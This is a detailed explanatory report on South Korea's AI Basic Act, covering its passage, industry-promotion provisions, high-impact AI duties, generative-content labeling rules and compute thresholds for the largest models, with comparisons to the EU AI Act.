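# South Korea's AI Basic Act

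## How the law came about, what it promotes and whom it covers

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general statute on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 1 says the law's purpose is to protect human rights and dignity, improve the quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness, according to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). Articles 6 to 26 are mostly about planning, funding and promoting an AI industry, while Articles 31 to 36 put duties on companies whose AI falls into certain categories. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) administers both parts. It drafts the Enforcement Decree, a binding presidential decree that fills in thresholds and procedures,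 and publishes non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the law.

South Korea was the first country to combine a national AI strategy, industrial policy and regulation in one statute, according to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. It combined them largely because it was hard to get a bill through the National Assembly.

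### Five years to a vote

*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) gives the most detailed history, starting with the government's National AI Strategy of December 2019. The strategy promised a basic legal framework for AI and called for regulators to "allow first, regulate later". New AI products could launch by default, and restrictions would follow if problems appeared. The science ministry gave the drafting to one of its agencies, and lawmakers introduced eleven bills in the Assembly that sat from 2020 to 2024. A subcommittee approved a merged version on 14 February 2023.

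That version failed over the allow-first clause. In March 2023 civic groups held an emergency press conference to oppose the bill, which they said focused solely on promoting the industry. In August the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, recommended deleting the clause and adding a human rights impact assessment. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended.

The next Assembly started again with nineteen bills, which its science committee merged on 26 November 2024. The merged bill dropped the allow-first clause and replaced "high-risk AI" with "high-impact AI", a term from a Canadian bill that expired eleven days after the Korean bill passed. On 17 December, the chair of the judiciary committee conceded that parts of the bill might be unfinished but said that it should go ahead anyway, "with the passenger doors open", and be amended later. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared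 martial law two weeks earlier, and the Assembly had since impeached him. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* records that the bill still passed with overwhelming support from both sides.

By then the drafters had a foreign model, the European Union's AI Act, which was adopted in June 2024. That law bans some uses of AI, puts detailed duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems (deployers are businesses or public bodies that use the systems in their work), requires disclosure for some other systems, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Korea adopted much of this approach in a milder form, with no banned practices and far smaller fines.

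South Korea was the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to enact a comprehensive law regulating AI, and the first single country to do so. It was also the first to have all of such a law in application, because the EU is phasing in its own. *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) gives the EU's start dates as August 2025 for the general-purpose rules, August 2026 for most of the rest and August 2027 for high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months. The whole Korean Act took effect on one day, though the ministry is withholding fines for at least the first year. These rankings leave out Peru's 2023 AI law, which Park counts as a general one and whose implementing regulation took effect on the same day as the Korean Act.

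### Why one law does both jobs

Park is a participant in this story as well as a critic. A law professor at Seoul National University, Park advised the ministry against copying the EU in 2021, later chaired a group that drafted amendments to the Act, and works with a division of the presidential council that now wants the law changed. (The ministry also part-funded the research, which Park discloses.)

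Park argues that the ministry wanted speed above all. Combining subsidies and duties in one bill gave every constituency something to vote for, which political scientists call logrolling. Ministry officials implied informally that their main goal was a legal basis for promoting AI, and that they could not win over civic groups and progressive lawmakers without some regulation. Park sees rivalry with other agencies as another motive. AI policy had gone to the part of the ministry that descends from the old telecommunications regulator, and a law covering AI in every industry strengthened its position against those agencies. Park acknowledges that the ministry was also under real pressure, since the Korean public tends to blame the government when an accident happens and no law is in place.

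The ministry described the bill as "balancing facilitation and regulation" while it was pending, and afterwards described the Act as "pro-innovation". In a press release of 22 January 2026, the ministry called the Act a law focused on industry promotion that follows a principle of "minimum necessary regulation".

These accounts differ less than they seem to, since both put promotion first. Park's claim of logrolling seems well supported, because a bill with few safeguards had just failed and one with more passed. The turf motive is harder to establish. It rests on the ministry's institutional history and Park's reading of it, and a ministry that sincerely wanted one consistent set of rules would probably have drafted something similar.

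### What the Act promotes

Article 6 requires the science ministry to write a master plan for AI every three years, covering talent, investment priorities, ethics and the response to social change. The Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the Strategy Council) approves the plan and decides on research strategy and investment. When it recommends changing a law, the responsible ministry must draw up a plan to do so. The council began as the National AI Committee and took its present name in September 2025, when it also gained wider powers and a secretariat. In February 2026 it finalized an action plan with 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations. Its subcommittees help review the government's AI budget, which ITIF puts at 10.1 trillion won for 2026, up from 3.3 trillion the year before.

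The AI Safety Institute, which analyzes risks and develops methods for evaluating AI systems, opened in November 2024, before the Act that gives it a statutory basis had passed. The AI Policy Center, which is meant to support the master plan with research and forecasts, did not yet exist when Lee wrote in July 2026.

Most of the remaining provisions authorize particular kinds of support:

- The ministry must run a platform that gathers AI training data in one place for private firms to use, in principle free of charge (Article 15).
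- National and local government can pay for consulting, training and part of the cost when businesses and public institutions adopt AI (Article 16).
- Small and medium-sized firms get priority in support programs, and start-ups get help with training, financing and commercialization (Articles 17 and 18).
- Government can designate regional clusters of AI firms, open shared sites for testing products, and support data centers, with attention to small firms, research institutions and regional balance (Articles 23 to 25).

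The Assembly has kept adding to this half of the Act. An amendment promulgated on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect, provided for new AI research institutes, preference for AI products in public procurement, and help with the cost of AI services for people with poor access to them, such as disabled and elderly people. 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported the procurement and access provisions as taking effect on 21 July. The Legal Wire, a legal news service, wrongly included them when it gave 22 January as the start date for the whole amendment.

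The July rules extend cost support beyond people with "poor access" to talented people at universities outside the Seoul area and to science and engineering professionals, Asia Business Daily reported. Public bodies must give AI products priority consideration in procurement, but they do not have to buy them. An industry association with statutory status checks whether a product uses AI, and the ministry can authorize other bodies to do the same.

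The cabinet approved a further amendment, on training data, on 13 October 2026. It takes effect in April 2027, six months after promulgation. According to 김 (2026), in *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대…국무회의 통과*, anyone who produces AI training data in a government-funded project will have to supply it to AI Hub, a public repository. The ministry has run AI Hub since 2018, and it held 945 government-funded datasets at the end of 2025. Exceptions cover trade secrets, personal data, copyright, national security and similar grounds to be listed by decree. The organization running the project decides whether an exception applies, so much of the rule's effect will depend on how tightly the decree words the exceptions.

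ITIF likes the general idea of this half of the Act but objects to several details. Its main objection is to Article 17, which gives small firms preference for support. ITIF accepts that small firms create jobs and spread technology, but it argues that large firms carry most of the AI investment and can sell worldwide, so the preference risks sending money to the wrong place. It would offer support regardless of firm size. It also thinks that Article 13 ties public research too closely to fixed themes such as safety and privacy, and that industry should write technical standards, with government acting only as convener.

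The Assembly has not adopted the main suggestion, since the amended text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) still has an article on special support for small and medium enterprises. The preference also has some merit. The Act's duties apply to firms of every size, as Lee points out, and small firms rarely have compliance staff. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% did not feel ready for the law. Priority in subsidies offsets some of that burden. Whether it also leaves larger firms with too little support depends on actual spending, and ITIF argues the point mainly from principle.

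ITIF also worries about the Strategy Council, which it calls a de facto master regulator without the expertise of the health, finance or transport ministries. Later events partly support this concern. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reported that the council settled a legislative policy for the whole government on 6 November 2026. But the policy is to amend the Basic Act and existing laws before writing new ones, which leaves room for the sector-specific rules ITIF prefers.

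### Whom the Act regulates

The duties attach to three categories of AI, each with its own test.

| Category | What brings a system in | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI | Its use: a listed field, such as hiring, lending, medical devices or drinking water, where it may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights | Articles 33–35, plus notice to users under Article 31 |
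| Generative AI | Its technique: it produces text, sound, images or other output by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data | Notice and labeling under Article 31 |
| High-performance AI | Its scale: at least 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, plus two further criteria in the decree | Safety measures under Article 32 |

The Act regulates only "AI business operators", of which there are two kinds. An AI developer develops AI and provides it to others, while an AI-using operator offers products or services built on a developer's AI. One company can be both. A "user" is a person or firm that receives the product or service, and has no duties under the Act. The law also recognizes "affected persons", whose life, safety or rights an AI system significantly affects even if they never use it.

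The Act applies to activity abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, and the largest foreign operators must appoint a representative in the country. The Act excludes defense and national security. The Strategy Council decided at its November meeting to pursue separate legislation for them, 김 reported.

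The categories and roles can combine, as when a Korean company trains a generative model and screens loan applications with it. The model is generative AI because of how it works, and the screening can also be high-impact AI because loan assessment is on the list. If it is, both sets of duties apply. The model is very unlikely to be high-performance AI, because no Korean model had reached the computing threshold when Park wrote in early 2026. If a later version reached it and met the other criteria, the safety duties would also apply, even if the loan screening stayed the same.

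Suppose the company sells its screening service to banks. It is then a developer, because it built the AI and provides it, and also an AI-using operator, because it offers a service based on that AI. The bank is a user, even though it is the one turning people down, because the ministry's guideline, as Park describes it, treats a business that merely uses AI in its own work as a user. The bank therefore has no duties under the Act and receives most of the protection owed to "users", while the applicant is only an affected person.

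Suppose instead that the company lends its own money. Under the guideline, a firm is not an AI-using operator if it uses AI only internally or passes on AI-produced results. The applicant receives a loan decision rather than an AI product, so the company may have no high-impact duties for that decision. It would still be a developer for any model it supplies to others. Under the EU AI Act, the same lender would have at least a deployer's duties.

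The Korean Act has three separate tests, and an AI system can meet none of them or several at once. Lawyers and officials often call laws of this kind "risk-tiered", though the term suggests that each system belongs to exactly one tier. A company's duties also depend on whether it provides the AI to someone else. A person refused a loan has no way of knowing whether the company does.

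## High-impact AI: which systems count and what their operators must do

The Act's longest list of duties applies to high-impact AI. In CSET's translation, Article 2 defines this as AI systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in a listed field. Park sorts the ten listed fields by the kind of harm involved. In energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities and transport, the danger is mainly physical. In the other five, it is mainly to people's rights. These are healthcare provision, criminal investigations that use biometric data such as faces or fingerprints, decisions by public bodies about services and charges, school assessment, and judgments with a large effect on someone's rights or obligations, such as hiring and lending. The government can add fields by decree.

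### The two-step test

The science ministry's guideline splits the definition of high-impact AI into two questions, as Eichen explains in an analysis for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An operator asks whether the system is used in a listed field and, if so, whether it could significantly affect life, safety or rights there. According to BKL's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a law firm's summary of the draft guideline, the operator answers the second question by weighing how essential the rights at stake are and how much the AI raises the risk to them, and can also consider the system's benefits and social acceptability.

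The final guideline sets separate criteria for each sector, most of which involve human review. A system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority reviews its output in substance and makes the final decision. For medical devices, the test is the device's class under a separate law on digital medical products. The resulting category is narrow. Park's list of covered systems includes fully automated hiring, fully automated water and electricity supply, medical devices in the highest risk class, and cars at automation level 4 or above, which can drive without human intervention.

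In January 2026 the government said that no domestic service yet qualified as high-impact AI, though level 4 self-driving cars might in future (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Even those cars may have few duties under the Act, because the decree exempts self-driving cars from some or all of the operator duties if they comply with the laws for their own sector. It does the same for digital medical products, nuclear facilities and self-navigating ships.

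Article 33 leaves classification to the operator, who must review the system before providing it. An operator who is unsure can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the system's status, and the ministry can consult a specialist committee. According to the ministry's guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, a firm that concludes on its own that its system is high-impact can start complying without asking. Eichen writes that the ministry's answer is administrative guidance and does not bind a court. Because firms can skip confirmation, the number of confirmations would be a poor measure of how many systems have qualified since January, and the notices that high-impact operators must publish would be a better one.

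The narrow reading is also open to challenge, because Article 2 does not mention automation. A court could decide that a tool has the "potential" to significantly affect job applicants' rights even if it only ranks them for a human manager. When the Act took effect, people in and around the industry already disagreed about how broad the high-impact category should be, according to BizHankook's *World's First 'AI Framework Act' Goes Into Full Effect*. Some wanted it to cover only systems that make the final decision without a human, while others wanted it to cover every algorithm that might infringe fundamental rights. The ministry adopted a revised guideline on 29 January, one week after the first version, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026).

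### One loan model, two loan officers

When a company sells a loan-screening model to a bank, the model meets the first condition for high-impact AI because lending is a listed field. At one branch, an officer reads each application, compares the model's score with the applicant's income and debts, and has the authority to overrule the model. The model is probably not high-impact there, because the officer makes the decision.

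If a bank's loan officer approves whatever the model recommends, the decision rests on the model's output even though a human signs the form. The guideline treats this kind of rubber-stamping as a sign of high-impact AI. Other factors also count, including whether the decision makes a major change to someone's rights and whether the person can recover from the harm. A refused mortgage would presumably count more than a refused store card.

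The software is identical at both branches. The company selling it has to classify it before providing it, but the classification depends on how carefully the bank's staff will read the files. The company could require proper review in the contract, but it would have trouble checking that staff do it.

Financial regulators are pushing banks toward the first kind of officer. Under the Financial Services Commission's guidelines (FSC, 2026), AI should for now serve as an aid under human supervision. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Fully Support AX in Finance* (2026) reports that employees bear final responsibility for decisions and that the guidelines took effect on 22 June 2026. A bank that follows the guidelines in substance will usually keep its loan models out of the high-impact category.

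This is a mixed result for applicants. Human oversight is one of the duties attached to high-impact AI, but a system that already has good oversight generally falls outside the category, so its operators do not have to meet the other duties. A conscientious loan officer can still rely on a score that is biased against some applicants, and may have no way to see the bias.

### What operators must do

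Article 34 requires five measures and allows the Strategy Council to add more. The ministry's guideline divides the work between developers and AI-using operators roughly as follows, in Eichen's account:

| Measure | Developer | AI-using operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identifies and treats risks from design, data, training and testing; passes records on | Does the same for risks in actual use, including misuse, and updates the analysis from incidents and complaints |
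| Explanation | Documents how the system works, its limits and its training data | Writes and publishes a procedure for explaining results to users |
| User protection | Builds in safe design, error detection and defenses against attack | Tests the system in its real setting; lets users object, ask for explanations and seek compensation |
| Human oversight | Designs the criteria and tools for intervention | Keeps the ability to pause or disable the system; trains end users |
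| Documents | Keeps evidence of its measures for five years | Keeps evidence of its measures for five years |

Both kinds of operator must also publish the main points of their risk, explanation and user-protection plans, at their premises or online, along with the name and contact details of the person who oversees the system. They can leave out trade secrets.

The Ministry of Science and ICT takes a relaxed view of what this involves. Firms can give the oversight role to existing staff, although the ministry recommends that risk managers be independent of the development team. Firms should explain a result in detail when it seriously affects a user's rights, and can otherwise give a general description of the system. Human oversight can involve an expert re-examining a decision when a user objects, or staff explaining the grounds for it using the system's logs, and does not mean watching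 the system around the clock. Under Article 34, the ministry can only "recommend" that operators follow its detailed version of the five measures. The broad duties are still binding, and the ministry can order a firm that neglects them to comply, as Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) notes.

If the developer has carried out the measures on risk, explanation and user protection, Article 27 of the decree treats the AI-using operator as having carried them out too, unless the operator has made a major change to the system's function. If the developer has done only part of the work, the operator gets credit for that part. The operator must still handle human oversight and documents itself. Eichen thinks that operators must also adapt the developer's measures to their own setting, but the decree's wording is more generous, and the guideline describes the rule as an exemption meant to prevent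 duplicate regulation. Operators may struggle to get the material they need from a developer, which only has to make efforts to cooperate when they ask for it.

An operator that makes a major change to the system loses this shortcut and becomes a developer. Under the guideline, a change is major if the system is no longer recognizably the one the developer supplied, judged by its performance, risk, purpose, field of use and reliability. For example, a company that builds a general-purpose language model into its own loan-screening product becomes the developer of a high-impact system and takes on both columns of duties. The operator-duty guideline explains this shift in roles, although Park writes that the guidelines do not explain how roles shift after such changes. Park also complains, with more justification, that the guidelines do not specify whether the maker of the original general-purpose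 model is free of high-impact duties.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise a similar problem. The guideline sensibly advises a firm that builds on one to look up its known vulnerabilities, test it from the outside, add filters and be ready to switch to another model. But developers are supposed to give information and training to the operators that use their AI, and Park points out that a developer that posts its model on a public repository often does not know who those operators are.

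### The impact assessment

Under Article 35, an operator "shall endeavor" to assess how high-impact AI will affect people's fundamental rights before providing a product that uses it, with attention to vulnerable groups. The operator identifies who might be affected, works out which constitutional rights are involved and how badly the product could harm them, and records how it will reduce the harm. An assessment done for another framework, such as the EU's, may be enough.

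Operators only have to try to carry out an impact assessment, whereas under Article 34 they "shall implement" their measures. Park notes that an operator who skips the assessment faces neither an order nor a fine. The Act relies instead on a commercial incentive. Under the ministry's impact assessment guideline, *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), public bodies must give priority to products that have been through an assessment. That could matter to a company that sells software to welfare offices, but a company that sells only to private banks has very little reason to do one.

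Park objects that the wrong party assesses the AI's impact. The ministry interprets the Act as giving this job to the firm selling the AI, which never meets the people affected and has to imagine how its customers will use the product. A different law will require public bodies that use AI to assess its impact themselves from 28 February 2027. Park would start with public bodies under the AI Basic Act too.

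### How the EU's high-risk rules differ

Park illustrates the difference with a hiring tool. One company develops the tool, a second resells it, a third uses it to recruit, and a fourth party, the job applicant, is affected by the result. Under the EU AI Act, the developer is a "provider" and the recruiting company a "deployer". Both have duties meant to protect the applicant, while the reseller has lighter ones, such as checking that the product has its conformity mark. In Korea, the developer and the reseller have the duties, and they must protect the "user", which is the recruiting company.

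Eichen says the Korean system divides duties by the stage of the AI's life each firm controls, whereas Park thinks it assigns duties to firms without control. Both are partly right. The guideline separates building from operating, but under the ministry's interpretation, the "AI-using operator" responsible for the operating stage is usually another supplier, not the company whose staff act on the output.

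South Korea's "high-impact" category also differs from the EU AI Act's "high-risk" category. In the EU, a model that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk even if a loan officer reviews every case, because the exceptions do not cover systems that profile individuals.

In remarks published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Oh Byung-il, director of the Korean civic group Digital Justice Network, contrasted Korea's lack of prohibited practices with the EU's bans on facial recognition in public spaces, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Oh's summary is a little broad, since the EU's facial recognition ban covers live use by police and has exceptions, but the contrast is real. Korea's Act lists biometric analysis for criminal investigations as a high-impact field, so it permits the practice subject to the high-impact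 duties. The Act does not list emotion recognition at work and would apply to it mainly where it feeds into a judgment such as a hiring decision.

A bill introduced in summer 2026 by Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other lawmakers would close part of that gap. The current list of high-impact AI covers hiring but not what happens afterwards. The bill would add systems that significantly influence job placement, task allocation and personnel management for employees and other people who provide labor. It was one of nine bills to amend the Act filed between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). On 7 August, seven were before the Assembly's science committee and two were still in a public notice period.

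Korea's high-impact duties took effect before the EU's high-risk rules, which the European Commission proposed to delay in its Digital Omnibus package. The ministry plans to revise its impact assessment guideline once the EU publishes its template. Park asks why Korea rushed to go first if it meant to follow the EU's format.

### Users and affected persons

The most serious objection to these rules is that they protect the users of AI systems rather than the people affected by them. Article 34 calls for a plan to protect users. If a bank is the user, then the rights to object, request an explanation and seek compensation belong to the bank, not to the applicant it turned down. The impact assessment is the only provision written for affected persons, and it is also the only one of these duties that an operator can ignore without consequence.

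Civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission had pressed the government on this while it was drafting the decree. A report for APC (2025), an international network of digital rights groups, lists inadequate rights and remedies for affected persons among the Act's main failings, along with its narrow high-impact category and lack of prohibitions. On 21 December 2025, the commission called for changes to the decree to protect human dignity and other rights. The day after the Act took effect, four organizations, including the Digital Justice Network, said in the title of a joint statement that the law "turns a blind eye to citizens' safety and human rights".

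Park agrees that the law should protect affected persons and compares it with environmental law, which protects everyone whom pollution might harm, not just the polluter's customers. But Park traces the problem to the ministry's decision to treat businesses such as the bank as users. That decision spared companies in every industry a new burden, but it shifted the duties meant for those businesses to developers and resellers.

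Park thinks this makes little sense for anyone. Telecom law protects customers because a phone company has power over them, but an AI vendor has no such power over banks or hospitals, which can protect themselves by contract. Under the guideline, the vendor must still plan how to compensate the bank if something goes wrong. It is also supposed to monitor the system and gather feedback during use, often without access to the place where the bank uses it. Resellers, many of them start-ups, take on duties that the EU gives to much larger deployers.

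Civic groups want stronger rights and a wider category of high-impact AI, while Park would remove most deployment-stage duties and rely on each sector's laws to protect citizens. How well that would work depends on those laws, which probably protect airline passengers better than rejected job applicants.

Industry objects to the same definitions. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, complained that the draft decree used "AI business operator" too broadly and inconsistently, which left firms unsure of their obligations. It asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers and deployers, and to define users as the people who ultimately receive a product, excluding companies that build AI into their own services. Civic groups and a law professor who favors lighter regulation also find fault with how the law allocates duties and protections, so the objection is hard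 to dismiss as industry self-interest.

The ministry has partly addressed this objection by advising operators, in its guideline, that the protection plan should take affected people into account when the user is not the person directly affected. This advice is helpful to a well-meaning vendor, but it has no basis in the wording of Article 34, and an applicant could not enforce it. In response to criticism that the law is vague, the ministry points to its guidelines and to a help desk that advises companies on whether the law covers their systems. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, told reporters that the law had passed not because it was perfect, but because the country "needed a foundation to keep the discussion going".

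The courts may not accept the ministry's reading. Park thinks that "AI-using operator" more naturally describes a business that uses AI, such as a bank, and that the legislature probably meant this, since it modeled the Act on the EU's law. Accounts of the guideline also differ. Park understands it to exclude firms that use AI internally for their own business, while Eichen describes a narrower exclusion for internal experiments, testing and reference. If a court agreed with Park about the statute, banks, hospitals and employers would have duties that the ministry has told them they do not have. That alone would not make their applicants and patients "users", which is one reason the Strategy Council has asked the ministry to amend the Act itself.

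## Labeling generated content and the safety rules for the largest models

The high-impact rules cover few services so far, but the transparency rules in Article 31 apply to almost any company that offers a chatbot or an image generator to people in Korea. Shin & Kim, in *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026), expects them to affect businesses more than any other duty in the Act. The safety rules in Article 32 concern only a handful of the world's largest models, and may not yet apply to any.

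### What Article 31 requires

| Duty | When it applies | How an operator can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | A product or service uses high-impact or generative AI | A statement in the contract, terms of use, manual or packaging, on the screen, or where the service takes place |
| Output label | Generative AI produced the output | A mark that people can see or hear, or a machine-readable mark plus at least one notice in text or speech |
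| Deepfake disclosure | AI produced sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality | A notice or label that people can clearly recognize |

Machine-readable marks include watermarks, which are signals hidden in the pixels or sound, and metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the content. "Deepfake" here covers any realistic scene, including one with no real person in it.

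The Act places all three duties on "AI business operators". In Eichen's account of the ministry's guidelines, only the AI-using operator that provides the product to users has to carry them out. This includes a developer that runs its own chatbot, but not one that only supplies a model to other firms. Shin & Kim's account differs slightly. In its example of software that makes actors look younger, both the developer of the technology and the firm that sells the service to film studios have transparency duties, while the studio has none because it is a user.

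The decree exempts operators from some or all of the notice and labeling duties when the use of AI is obvious, for instance from the product's name or on-screen text, or when they use AI only for internal business.

The advance notice, like the high-impact protections, goes only to the user. A bank must be told that its loan-screening software uses high-impact AI, but the loan applicant need not be.

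### Inside a service and outside it

The guidelines are more relaxed about content that stays inside the service that produced it, and allow the label to appear in the interface. A chatbot can show a notice at the start of a conversation or keep a logo on the screen. A game can identify a character as AI in the character's name, and a document-writing tool can show one logo instead of labeling every output.

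When users can download or share the output, the label must stay attached to it. The label can go in a text file's header or metadata, or in a comment in computer code. For an ordinary image, the operator can use either a visible logo or a hidden mark. If it uses a hidden mark, it must also tell users when they download the image that AI generated it.

That notice goes to the user who typed the prompt, who already knows where the picture came from. A friend who receives the picture later sees no label. Park reports that the chair of the Assembly's science committee told the ministry to require the extra notice, and Park sees no sound justification for it.

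Deepfakes need a label that people can see or hear, not just a hidden mark. A realistic video must show its label, such as a logo, for as long as the AI-generated footage lasts, while realistic audio needs only a short announcement at the start. The operator must also consider the age and physical abilities of its main users. For artistic and creative works, the operator can instead show the label before or after the main content, or use a mark that viewers cannot see, so that the label does not spoil the work.

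### One video from model to viewer

Suppose a developer trains a video model and licenses it to the company behind a video-making app. A customer asks the app for a clip of a reporter standing in a flooded street in Seoul. In Eichen's account, the developer has no labeling duty because it does not provide the app. The app company must tell the customer in advance that the service uses generative AI. A label in the interface is enough while the customer watches the clip inside the app, but once the customer downloads it, the clip itself must show a label from beginning to end.

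The customer then crops out the logo and posts the clip online, where viewers see what looks like a news report with no label. The AI Basic Act does not prohibit this. Shin & Kim classes even a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora as a user, not an operator, and notes that the Act gives no basis for penalizing anyone except an operator when a mark disappears during distribution. A platform that only shows the clip has no labeling duty either.

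The platform may not be able to detect the clip automatically, because the app company could comply with a visible logo alone. The Act therefore requires the most easily removed mark on the content most likely to deceive, but not the mark that might survive cropping.

A bill to amend a separate law, the Network Act, would extend labeling duties to people who publish such content. (The Korean edition of Shin & Kim's newsletter describes them as people who post content, while the English edition refers to "ad publishers".)

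### Objections to the labeling rules

Park regards the overlap between the second and third paragraphs of Article 31 as a drafting error. Both paragraphs apply to the reporter clip, because it is generated output and is hard to tell from reality. The ministry handles this by treating deepfakes as a class of generated output with stricter rules, which is workable. Park also doubts that a line in the terms of use amounts to the "advance notice" the Act requires, and objects to notifying users who already know they are using AI. The decree's exception for obvious cases addresses much of that last objection.

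Park's objection to visible marks is stronger, since anyone can remove them by cropping an image or trimming a clip. Park would drop the requirement and let developers and platforms agree on hidden watermarks and the tools to detect them. Separate regulators would write rules against particular abuses, such as sexual deepfakes and attempts to deceive voters. This would help with people determined to deceive, but viewers don't benefit from hidden watermarks until platforms check for them. People who see an unaltered clip can at least learn from a visible logo that AI generated it. Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* quotes the ministry as describing watermarks only as a "minimum safety measure".

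Transparency was one of five issues that drew significant comment on the draft decree, according to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025). CCIA listed the transparency duties among its serious concerns, and ITIF calls labeling a "blunt" obligation. According to Park, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the government to exempt minor modifications from the transparency rules.

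안 reports that two bills from July 2026 respond to complaints like these. One, from Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and 16 other lawmakers, would exempt AI that only assists with simple editing, such as color correction or generating a background. Color correction is an easy case, but a new background can change what a picture means, for example by placing someone at a protest they never attended. The exemption would work better if it depended on how much the edit changes the picture's meaning.

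The other bill, from Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party, would split the marking duty. Developers would add machine-readable marks, and the companies that build services on their models would add marks that people can recognize. In the flood example, the clip would carry the developer's hidden mark and the app company's logo, so a platform might still identify the clip after the customer cropped it. The bill would put no duty on the customer.

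### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU already divides labeling duties in roughly this way. Under Article 50, providers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic content, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. Providers must also tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. As in Korea, the rules on deepfakes are lighter for artistic works. The marking duty does not cover standard editing or changes that do not substantially alter the original or its meaning, which is a better test than a list of editing tools.

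The larger difference is in who counts as a deployer. A media company or professional video-maker that uses the app would be a deployer in the EU and would have to disclose that the flood was fake, whereas Korea would treat either one as a user. The EU rule does not cover purely personal use of AI, so a hobbyist could still post the clip without a label.

Jie describes Korea's transparency duties as narrower than the EU's, while Park calls the Korean notice requirement considerably broader, because they are describing different things. Korea requires advance notice for every service that uses generative or high-impact AI, unless an exception applies, whereas the EU ties its notices to direct interaction with people and to certain high-risk uses. But Korea puts no deepfake duty on the businesses that publish the content. In the EU, deployers that use a high-risk system to make decisions about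 people must also tell those people, so the loan applicant would receive a notice.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are dated 20 July, about six months after Korea's guidelines. They accompany a code of practice on AI-generated content, which Korea's ministry could use as a model if it revises its own technical advice.

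### The threshold for high-performance AI

Article 32 applies to AI systems that took a very large amount of computation to train. The Act leaves the amount to the decree, which also adds two conditions that the Act does not mention. A system must meet all three criteria:

- The developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations in total to train it. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.
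- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- Its risks could have broad and significant effects on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The 10^26 figure is a total number of operations, but Eichen and Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, mistakenly give it as operations "per second". Running continuously, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would reach a total of 10^26 in about 116 days. Reaching 10^26 operations per second would take 100 billion of these chips.

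A common rule of thumb gives a model's training total:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

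| Hypothetical model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Total operations | EU line (10^25) | Korean line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 1 trillion parameters | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| 1 trillion parameters, mixture of experts | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

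A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only the active ones count in the estimate. One model with a trillion parameters can therefore exceed both thresholds while another falls below both. The rule of thumb covers the main training run, but the Korean threshold is cumulative, so later rounds of training presumably count as well.

### What developers must do

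The Act requires developers of the largest AI models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to send the results to the ministry. The details are in documents that rank below the decree. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft ministry notice on what to document and when to file, and non-binding guidelines that rank below the notice.

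In Eichen's account of the final rules, the developer looks for risks using past incidents, research and red-team tests, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, and updates this work every quarter. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams then judges how severe and likely each risk is. After adding a safeguard, the developer must repeat the assessment to check that the safeguard worked.

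A developer must report a safety incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it. It must submit an initial response report within seven days and a report on how it resolved the incident within 15. Incidents include loss of control over the system, leaks of sensitive information, and harmful or illegal outputs, if the effect on life, safety or rights is significant. Developers write their own criteria for what counts. Since a popular chatbot probably produces some harmful output every day, much depends on those criteria, and Park's complaint that the safety guideline is broad and ambiguous seems fair on this point.

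The developer must file documents on its risk management and incident response within three months of determining that a system meets the criteria. It has one month to file again if it discovers new risks or makes a change that increases risk.

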